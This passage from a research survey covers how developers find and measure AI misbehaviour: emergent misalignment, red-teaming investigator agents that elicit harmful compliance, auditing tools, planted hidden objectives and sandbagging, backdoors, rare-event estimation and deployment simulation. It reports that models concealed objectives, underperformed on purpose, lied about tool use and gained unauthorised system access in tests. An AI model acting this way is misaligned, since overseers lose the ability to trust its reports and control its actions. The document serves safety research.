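4. They read the texts that most strongly activated the ten features with the largest effects.

The feature with the strongest effect represented a "toxic persona". Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment by rewarding a model for bad advice, without showing it any examples. They suggest that the model already had a representation of a malicious character, because a reward is a single number and can't describe one.

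*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) searched a million web documents for text that activated similar features in four other models, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits the idea that models learn to imitate villains from ordinary text and that training on bad advice strengthens this tendency. Proving that the stories are responsible would require training a model without them.

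The effect also varies from question to question. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could partly predict which questions would later get misaligned answers. This could help developers choose test questions, now that they know to look for the problem. The effect is also fairly easy to repair in at least one case, since 200 good examples removed the misalignment caused by insecure code.

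### From human red-teaming to trained investigators

Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave, as an attacker would. Human red-teamers talk to a model, notice something odd and follow it up. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) write in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* that people have discovered many surprising behaviours through open-ended conversation, but that this is expensive and hard to do on a large scale.

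Li and colleagues, some of whom work at the research organisation Transluce, therefore train a model to do part of the job. Given a response that someone wants to see, this investigator writes a prompt likely to produce it. Its training has four steps:

1. Send the target model many ordinary prompts and record its responses.
2. Train the investigator to work backwards and predict each prompt from the response.
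3. Have the investigator write several prompts for each desired response, and train it to prefer those that make the response more probable.
4. Repeat step 3, but penalise prompts that earlier versions of the investigator would have written.

The penalty stops the investigator from using the same trick every time. To get the response "over the lazy dog", for example, it could always write "Repeat after me: over the lazy dog". In step 4, the score of a prompt x for a response y is

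log P(y | x) − λ log Q(x | y),

where P is the probability that the target gives the response, Q is the probability that earlier investigators would write the prompt, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the "repeat after me" prompt works 90% of the time, and earlier investigators would write it one time in ten. "The quick brown fox jumps" works only half the time, but they would write it one time in a million. With λ = 0.5 and natural logarithms, the scores are about 1.0 and 6.2, so the training favours the second prompt.

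The investigators got Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, to comply with every request in a subset of a standard collection of harmful requests, and to make false statements in 85% of attempts. Someone still has to describe the behaviour first. To cover a wider range of behaviours, Li and colleagues took descriptions of unusual behaviour from a psychology manual, and the investigators succeeded with more than 80% of these.

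### Auditors that invent scenarios

Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, can start from a much vaguer idea. A researcher writes a short seed instruction, such as to test how the target model behaves when it discovers fraud at work. An auditor model turns this into a scenario and talks to the target, playing the user and simulating any tools. According to a summary of the release, *Petri*, the auditor can also change the target's standing instructions or return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript.

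Anthropic says this lets researchers test an idea about a model's behaviour with only minutes of hands-on work. The auditor can follow up on an unexpected response, which isn't possible with a fixed list of questions. But the seeds still influence what it finds.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios. It also added measures to make conversations more realistic, because models may behave differently if they recognise a test. Version 3.0 followed in May 2026, when Anthropic handed the project to Meridian Labs, an independent non-profit. Researchers can now adjust the auditor and the target separately (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic says it has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

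Once someone has noticed a behaviour, another Anthropic tool, Bloom, can measure it. A researcher names the behaviour, and Bloom generates scenarios and reports how often the behaviour appears and how severe it is (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, *Bloom*, 2025). Anthropic warns that fixed tests can end up in the training data of later models, and generating new scenarios helps with this problem. Bloom's rates apply to the scenarios it generates, which may be quite different from those in which people use the model.

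A tendency can persist in later models after developers have found it. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both tendencies in its published assessments of earlier models.

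### How often are automated judges wrong?

Nobody can read all the transcripts that these tools produce, so the results depend on judge models. Gupta and colleagues report that Bloom's scores correlate strongly with human labels. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a judge to look for signs that a model recognised a test. They checked 186 of the judge's verdicts by hand and agreed with 97% of them.

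When a behaviour is rare, even a judge with a small error rate can flag mostly harmless transcripts. Suppose one transcript in 1,000 is harmful, and the judge catches every harmful one but wrongly flags 3% of the harmless ones. Among 100,000 transcripts, it will flag 100 harmful ones and about 3,000 harmless ones. People would then have to read about 3,100 transcripts to find the 100 harmful ones.

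Some mistakes come from confusing similar things. In three of the five disagreements described in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026), a judge counted a polite request as a threat. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' system flagged 2 of 50 ordinary programming conversations as showing awareness of a test, but both were about designing tests.

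Failures that a judge misses are harder to notice, because people tend to read only the transcripts it flags. Researchers can estimate how many it misses by reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts, though a sample of a few hundred will probably miss failures that occur once in 10,000 transcripts.

### Hunting for planted flaws

Researchers can measure how well a search works by training a model to have a flaw, then asking people or AI agents who don't know what it is to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025 with a model trained on documents describing 52 invented biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's responses during training. One was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to act on most of these biases and to conceal its objective of getting higher scores. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and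 colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams discovered the hidden objective.

In a harder experiment at the UK AI Security Institute, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately did worse on certain tests than they could. A second team of three or four people had to identify them. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations, it classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one underperforming model and wrongly flagged all three normal ones, which the first team had given odd habits as decoys. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. Guessing would have got two or three right on average, but one team and five models are too few to establish a general success rate.

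AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, so researchers can repeat the search hundreds of times. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways, and trained the models not to reveal these behaviours when asked. Some models promote themselves, for example, and others give only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

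The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned each target, then submitted ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times per target with each of 13 sets of tools, including these:

| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many generated texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
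| Chat, plus many messages that the target writes as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many responses whose opening words the tool chooses | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from the first version of Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to activations meant to make the target honest | 22.3% |

The second and third tools take the target out of the assistant role, in which it has learned to hide the behaviour. When the model that favours Anthropic staff had to write users' messages, it wrote messages from users who said they worked there. With this clue, the investigator found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on two versions of the model.

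Some tools made the search worse by distracting the investigator. The changes meant to increase honesty often led models to admit to faults they didn't have. Petri's standard seeds focused on opportunities for serious sabotage, and investigators who read its transcripts asked the target far fewer questions. With the transcripts, investigators found excessive agreement with users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone, but they found a hidden concern for animals in only 37 runs, down from 60 with chat alone.

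Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The average success rate across tools ranged from 51.3% for the easiest type of model to 22.2% for the hardest, which was trained on examples of the behaviour and then given a stronger form of training against revealing it. Stronger investigators than Haiku 4.5 would probably do better. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which type of model most resembles one with a flaw that arose by accident.

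### Looking inside the model

A model's activations sometimes contain evidence that is missing from its responses. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature could become more active before their test questions revealed any misalignment, so it might give early warning. In AuditBench, a sparse autoencoder helped investigators find one model's hidden opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone. But two prompt-only tools helped them find it in 15 of 16, and prompt-only tools did best overall.

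Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed a way to translate activations into ordinary sentences. One model describes an activation in words, and a second estimates the original numbers from the description. Training rewards the first model when the reconstruction is close, which encourages descriptions that carry information about the activation. After training, the reconstructions account for 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

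The researchers used this method on an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led them to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in other languages. People had already noticed the odd replies, so the method helped explain the behaviour rather than find it.

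AI investigators have also used descriptions of a model's activations to find a hidden objective. They examined a model like the one Marks and colleagues had made, and could identify its objective without seeing any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. However, the researchers took the activations from a layer where earlier work had located the relevant feature, and descriptions from a later layer didn't mention reward models. Someone looking for an unknown flaw wouldn't know which layer to choose.

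The descriptions also contain made-up details. One named a historical source that was on the same subject as the text being processed but did not appear in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated across several neighbouring words were more likely to be true.

Some researchers hope to go further and explain every part of a network. Nick Cammarata, of the AI company Goodfire, examined 500 randomly chosen neurons from GPT-2 XL, an early language model, and estimated in October 2026 that about 70% had one main meaning. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the model's neurons. But Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that such explanations can be guaranteed complete, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. A neuron with a harmless meaning might still contribute to a harmful plan in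 combination with others.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain models fully. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour and monitoring activations for problems that don't show in a model's responses. The team considers such monitoring increasingly urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. According to Smith in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier.

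### When a search finds nothing

How reassuring an unsuccessful search should be depends on how often it would miss a flaw that was there. Suppose someone believes beforehand that a model has a certain kind of flaw with probability p, and that the search would miss it with probability m. If the search finds nothing, the probability of the flaw falls to

pm / (pm + 1 − p),

ignoring false alarms. With p at 20%, the miss rates in AuditBench lead to very different conclusions:

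| Search | Chance of missing the flaw | Probability of the flaw afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| For the hidden concern for animals, using chat | 6% | 1.5% |
| For an average flaw, using the best tool | 42% | 9.5% |
| For a flaw in the hardest type of model, using an average tool | 78% | 16% |

Repeating the search may not help much, because the 42% miss rate is an average over flaws that the investigator nearly always finds and flaws that it nearly always misses. More runs of the same kind will probably keep missing the flaws that are nearly always missed. If each run instead had an independent 42% chance of missing a given flaw, five runs would all miss it only 1.3% of the time.

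Behaviours with hidden triggers are extremely hard to find by testing. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a model that answers entirely in French if the prompt contains a secret marker. An auditor who never types the marker could test the model for years without seeing this. The backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues designed are even harder to find, because no efficient search can find a prompt that triggers them.

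The rule of three doesn't apply to these searches either, because auditors choose prompts that seem likely to cause trouble. To estimate the failure rate among ordinary users, developers can replay real conversations with a new model.

Developers can make an unsuccessful search more informative by planting several flaws of the same kind in copies of the model and reporting how many the search finds. The result is only a rough guide. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted flaws may be easier to detect than natural ones, because fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples changes a small and recognisable part of a model's activations. Developers also can't plant a behaviour they haven't thought of, so no one has measured how often searches miss the kind of unexpected behaviour that Betley and colleagues found.

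## Can a behaviour too rare to observe be estimated?

Finding a flaw doesn't show how often users will encounter it. Developers usually test a language model on hundreds or thousands of prompts, but ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, as Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) note in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. If one response in a million were harmful, ChatGPT would produce more than 2,500 harmful responses a day, yet a test of 10,000 responses would have about a 1% chance of including one. By the rule of three, it would take about three million responses, all harmless, to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million.

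Several methods try to estimate such rates with far fewer responses. Many of them use a prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's response to that prompt shows a given behaviour. After one harmless response, this probability could still be one in ten or one in a billion.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five fairly small chat models, 10,000 times each. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its likeliest next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With ordinary random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the safest of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

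### Forecasting from the riskiest test prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the riskiest prompts in a small test to predict how risky the worst prompt will be among many more. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

−log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. They then assume that, among the riskiest prompts, the score increases in a straight line with log n, where n means "the riskiest one in n prompts".

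Suppose 1% of test prompts have an elicitation probability of at least 10^-6, and 0.1% have one of at least 10^-4. With natural logarithms, −log p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, which is a drop of a third. A straight line in the score means that −log p drops by another third each time n grows tenfold:

| Riskiest share of prompts | n | −log p | Score | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 13.8 | −2.63 | 10^-6 (measured) |
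| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.2 | −2.22 | 10^-4 (measured) |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.002 (forecast) |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | 4.1 | −1.41 | 0.017 (forecast) |

The worst of 100,000 prompts should therefore produce the behaviour about once in 60 responses, even if no prompt in the test produced it. The double logarithm keeps the forecast probabilities below 1. A straight line through log p would give 10^-2, then 1, then 100, which is impossible for a probability.

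The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes, one of which, the Gumbel, gives a straight line. Jones and colleagues have reasons to expect this shape, but if the tail has a different shape, the line will bend. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test, so a few unusual prompts can change the forecast.

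Researchers tested this method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very inaccurate.

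Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes a single run of the model to calculate. But a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full responses and checked them for a keyword. They correctly forecast whether the worst prompt's elicitation probability would exceed one half 75% of the time.

The method can also forecast the chance that the behaviour happens at least once when the model answers n prompts:

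1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If 100,000 prompts each have a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a behaviour, the chance that at least one of them does is about 63%. Blocking a few of those prompts would barely reduce that chance.

All these forecasts assume that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues ensured this by generating both in the same way. Real attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail, and ordinary users find new uses for a model after its release.

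### Importance sampling

Another approach, called importance sampling, is to make the rare behaviour common and then correct for the change. The simulation of three failing aircraft sensors used this approach.

Suppose a model begins its reply to a dangerous request with "Sure" one time in 1,000, and half of those replies are harmful. The elicitation probability is 0.0005, so 100 ordinary responses have only a 5% chance of including a harmful one. If we alter the model to begin with "Sure" half the time but otherwise continue as before, about 25 of 100 responses will be harmful. The original model is 500 times less likely to give each of these, so each counts as 1/500, or 0.002, of a harmful response. The estimate is 25 × 0.002 / 100 = 0.0005, which matches the original model's elicitation probability.

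In general, a response y to a prompt x counts as

P(y | x) / Q(y | x),

where P is its probability under the original model and Q its probability under the altered one.

An estimate from importance sampling is right on average as long as the altered model can give every harmful response that the original can. Unlike BEAVER's bounds, though, a single estimate can be badly wrong without any sign of trouble. Suppose the original model also begins with "As an expert" once in 100 times, and a fifth of those replies are harmful. The true probability is now 0.0025. If the altered model uses this opening only once in 100,000 times, almost every set of 100 responses will miss it and give an estimate near 0.0005, five times too low. In the rare set that includes one of these harmful replies, the reply counts as 1,000, and the estimated probability is about 10.

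Angell and colleagues make the altered model by adding a direction to the original model's activations, which makes it less likely to refuse. They limit extreme corrections by blending the two models' token probabilities, or by switching back to the original after the first few tokens. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses. For example, 500 responses were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000, although 500 ordinary responses would usually include no harmful ones.

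The researchers checked the estimates against 10,000 ordinary responses per request, leaving out requests that produced no harmful responses. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the accuracy of estimates far below 1 in 10,000, some of which were below 10^-11.

Angell and colleagues also had another model reword each request in 25 ways, without trying to make it more effective. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 10^-7 for "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" and 0.28 for "What is the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances?" The smaller probability is too low to check by ordinary sampling, but sampling did confirm that the riskiest rewordings produce harmful answers much sooner. A forecast based on one set of wordings could therefore be far too low for users who phrase their requests differently.

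These estimates can replace the fixed sentences in the tail forecast. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the worst risk in the other 70%, with good results. The test was fairly easy because they split the requests at random, so almost every request in the second group had a close paraphrase in the first.

### Rare outputs over random prompts

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) was the first paper to state this problem formally for language models. Wu and Hilton asked how often a model's output has some property when its prompts are drawn at random from a precisely defined distribution. The model always chose its most likely next token, so all the randomness came from the prompts.

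Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating how often a model's next token would be a particular one, when the true probability was between 10^-9 and 10^-5. One source of prompts produced "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by random capital letters and punctuation. They found the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion prompts through models with one, two and four layers. Each method could use only 65,536 runs.

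The best methods used importance sampling on the prompts. They favoured input tokens that raised the score of the target token, then corrected the estimate for this bias. Another method took the activations from ordinary prompts, split each into two parts and recombined the parts as if they were independent. This turned 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion combinations. This method was less accurate than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling.

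Wu and Hilton remained interested in the second approach because it doesn't have to find a prompt that triggers the behaviour. Suppose a model computes a 256-bit cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash, so importance sampling would estimate that hash's probability as zero. Treating the output as random gives the right answer for a typical hash, about 2^-256. Importance sampling could miss a well-hidden trigger in a model for the same reason.

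### Reaching a rare event in stages

Multilevel splitting divides one very rare event into several more common ones. An event with a probability of one in a million can be six stages, each with a probability of one in ten:

1. Draw 1,000 samples and score each by how close it comes to the event.
2. Keep the best 100 and set the threshold at the lowest score among them.
3. Copy these until there are 1,000 again, and alter the copies at random, rejecting any change that takes a score below the threshold.
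4. Repeat until the samples reach the event, then multiply the fractions kept at each stage.

This takes about 6,000 samples plus the work of altering them, whereas ordinary sampling would need several million to observe the event a few times.

Text is hard to alter slightly, since changing one word can change everything that follows. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, therefore alter the activations just before the model chooses its output. The method requires an estimate of which activations are likely, so they fit a statistical distribution to the activations that ordinary prompts produce.

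The new method had mixed results on Wu and Hilton's benchmark. When the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, it did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the recombination method on the two-layer model. When the scoring penalized underestimates much more heavily, the recombination method did best because it tended to overestimate. A developer worried about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer that bias.

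The fitted distribution may be wrong in the rare region that matters, and some of the activations may not correspond to any real text. The reference values are also uncertain, because at a probability of 10^-9, 4.3 billion prompts produce only about four examples. Parulekar and Liu describe their results as diagnostic estimates, not certified bounds.

Liu and colleagues apply a similar idea to responses as the model writes them. Suppose there are 100 partial responses, each representing 1% of the probability, and two seem likely to become harmful. The method copies these two until there are 50 and reduces the other 98 to 50. Each group keeps its total probability, so each response in the first group represents 0.02/50 = 0.0004 and each in the second 0.98/50 = 0.0196. If five responses from the first group and none from the second turn out to be harmful, the estimated probability of a harmful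 response is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002.

Every token comes from the original model, so the estimate is right on average however the method groups the responses. Poor grouping only makes it less precise. Liu and colleagues group the responses by the model's activations early in the response and by the judge's score later.

On requests to Llama 3.1 8B about illegal goods, this method's estimates averaged 0.31%, compared with 0.57% for the method of Angell and colleagues. The true rate was about 0.25%, which is high enough for ordinary sampling to measure, and there were only five runs. A harder test used a tiny story-writing model that produced toxic text with probability about 10^-5. For one prompt, the best versions of the method were about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling, while grouping at random was more than five times less efficient. Even with the best versions, estimates from individual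 runs varied by more than the probability being estimated.

Researchers can also reuse the responses if they change their definition of harm. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition after sampling, the estimates that used activations stayed within about 2% of the reference value. The estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was 58% off, because its altered model had specialised in the original kind of harm.

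### Can a model be analysed without running it?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work, wants to estimate rare failures from a model's weights without relying on samples of its behaviour. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, and each holds one time in a million. If an analysis of the model shows the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^-18. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes a few million samples, whereas observing the catastrophe would take about 10^18. As with the aircraft sensors, a single cause that triggered all three conditions could make the true probability far higher.

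ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it does not rely on unseen behaviour resembling behaviour already seen. Suppose a program has 2^100 possible inputs and outputs 1 on each of the 100 tested, but the only available analysis of its structure suggests an average output of 0. Ordinary sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2^100, with the untested inputs still estimated at 0, because nothing in the analysis links them to the tested ones.

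In its matching sampling principle, ARC conjectures roughly that every network's structure has an explanation that would let a mechanistic method make such estimates at least as accurately on average as random sampling, with about the same amount of computation. The explanation would be no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's own description. ARC expects mechanistic methods to do much better than sampling on trained networks, because these have a lot of structure to explain.

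### Passing cumulants through the layers

ARC's main method describes the activations in each layer by their cumulants, which are numbers that summarise a probability distribution. The first cumulant is the mean. Second-order cumulants are the variances, which measure spread, and the covariances, which measure how two units vary together. Third-order and higher cumulants measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The method starts with the cumulants of the inputs and calculates approximate cumulants for each layer from those of the layer before, until it reaches the output.

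The two-unit network from earlier shows how this works. Its output is

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Suppose x now follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. We can calculate the mean of y without running any inputs through the network. A standard formula gives each unit a mean of 0.399, so the mean of y is 0.798.

The next layer would also need the variance of y. Each unit has a variance of 0.341, and their covariance is −0.159 because whenever one is positive, the other is zero. Adding the two variances and twice the covariance gives the correct variance of 0.363. Treating the units as independent leaves out the covariance and gives 0.682, nearly twice the true value. Higher-order cumulants correct for more complicated relationships, but there are many more of them to calculate.

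Wu, Lecomte and colleagues tested this method in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (May 2026). An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a network in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method matched the accuracy of sampling with less computation, sometimes less than a hundredth as much.

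The method had a larger advantage for rare events. One test estimated the probability that a unit's value would exceed 3. Using about as much computation as it takes to draw 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities near two in a million with an average error of less than 30%. Drawing that many samples would almost always give an estimate of zero.

These networks were untrained, with random weights, and could not perform any useful task. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. The comparison counted arithmetic operations rather than running time, and ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the method often takes longer to run than sampling because the code isn't optimised.

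Random weights matter because they keep the distribution of activations close to a bell curve, so a few low-order cumulants describe it well. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and there are far too many to track them all. ARC hopes to produce "advice" during training that identifies the important ones, but has not yet shown how to do this.

### Doubts about ARC's plan

One of ARC's researchers has published an account of the plan's weaknesses. ARC has no precise definition of "mechanistic", although it considers its informal understanding good enough to guide research. It also doesn't fully understand any non-trivial case in which it has to identify a network's structure and use that structure to improve an estimate. The researcher writes that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

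Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights were scrambled this way, analysing the finished model would be hopeless, much as it is for the undetectable backdoors described earlier. ARC proposes watching the training and recording each structure as it forms. That might help a developer, but not a customer who receives only the finished weights.

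The method also needs a mathematical description of the inputs, and nobody can work out from a model's weights what people will ask it. ARC's researcher accepts that this description has to come from samples of real prompts. The justification is that training may have shaped the model to look good to its testers, but real prompts aren't shaped that way. This seems reasonable for ordinary users but not for attackers, who choose their prompts to get past the checks.

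### What would expose an error?

The methods depend on different assumptions, so different evidence would show that they are wrong:

| Method | What an accurate estimate depends on | What could expose an error |
|---|---|---|
| Tail forecast | Test prompts resemble users' prompts, and the line stays straight | A larger test, or records of use, with worse prompts than forecast |
| Importance sampling | The altered model finds all the main routes to the behaviour | A differently altered model that gives a much higher estimate |
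| Splitting partial responses | Early signs show which responses may become harmful | Repeated runs that disagree |
| Splitting activations | The fitted distribution is right for rare activations | Real prompts that trigger the behaviour more often than estimated |
| Cumulant propagation | Low-order cumulants describe the activations well | An estimate that changes a lot when the method includes higher orders |

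Researchers can check any of these methods against ordinary sampling if the behaviour is common enough. For the chat models, the largest samples had 10,000 responses per prompt, which is too few to check a probability of one in a million. Researchers can instead test a method on more common behaviours and see whether its errors grow as the behaviour becomes rarer. They can also compare two methods that make different assumptions. But if both methods use the same judge, and that judge misses some kind of harm, the two estimates may agree and still be far too low.

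## Can behaviour in use be predicted before release?

A developer replacing a model already knows a lot about what people will ask the new one, because people have been using the old one for months. OpenAI uses this knowledge in a method called deployment simulation, which replays real past conversations using the new model before its release.

### Replaying old conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

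1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list and freeze the instructions that a grading model uses to recognise each kind. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
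5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

If developers could change the grader after release, they could make a poor forecast look accurate by redefining what counts as misbehaviour.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts and conversations with attached files. For GPT-5.4 they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including these:

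| Flagged replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. It also predicted that hateful content would increase, but underestimated the increase. For the last two rows, it predicted a change in the wrong direction. Its forecast for calculator hacking, which means using a web browser tool as a calculator while pretending to search, was 21 times too low. Assuming no change would have given a figure about three times too low.

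### Did the forecasts beat simpler methods?

OpenAI's usual tests include challenging prompts, which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared these prompts with the simulation on nine kinds of forbidden content over three releases. In 13 of the 27 comparisons, the rate of forbidden content in real use rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those 13 cases, and the challenging prompts did so in 7.

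Three of the challenging prompts' six misses involved extremist content. The prompts drew no such content from any of the models, so they gave no forecast. Without those three cases, the other method was right in 9 of 10 comparisons and the challenging prompts in 7. Over all 27 comparisons, including the small changes, the totals were 20 and 16. The researchers also analysed two of the three releases only in retrospect.

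OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its typical forecast of how often a behaviour would occur was wrong by a factor of 1.5. But most rates change little between releases, so assuming no change is hard to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did better than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories and no better on average (p = 0.66). It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. However, assuming no change is bound to do badly in those categories, and a developer can't know in advance which ones they will be.

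Williams and colleagues registered their first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. These were not significantly better than either simpler method. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set, used in the table above, on 20 April, after the release but before they looked at the results. The second set at first seemed clearly better than estimates from the challenging prompts, but the researchers then found a mistake that had made those estimates less accurate. After the correction, the simulation was closer in 6 of 9 categories, and they no longer treat the result as confirmatory.

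To find the source of the errors, OpenAI had GPT-5.4 answer its users' messages a second time. If the simulation were perfect, the rates in it would match those in real use. Most of the largest errors showed up in this comparison, so they came from differences between the simulation and ChatGPT rather than from changes in what people asked. Without those differences, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI expects to fix much of this through engineering, but the forecasts have yet to confirm it.

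OpenAI says that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a behaviour at that rate would occur 12,500 times a day. Estimating rarer behaviours requires the tail forecasts and sampling methods described in the previous section. The simulation also covers only one reply at a time, so it can miss harm that builds up as a user and a model respond to each other.

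The audit in step 3 would have found calculator hacking before OpenAI released GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in these releases, and it was fairly common, so the result is only weak evidence of how well an audit would find something rarer.

### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task, and each result depends on files and websites that keep changing. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second model to simulate the tools' responses.

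They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. To measure realism, they showed another model, the judge, a real session and a simulated one, and asked which was real. At first it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge couldn't tell the two apart. The judge was based on GPT-5.4, so a more capable model might still notice a difference.

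### Can outsiders make the same forecasts?

Outside researchers, who can't see OpenAI's private conversations, can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT models. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with three recent models. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

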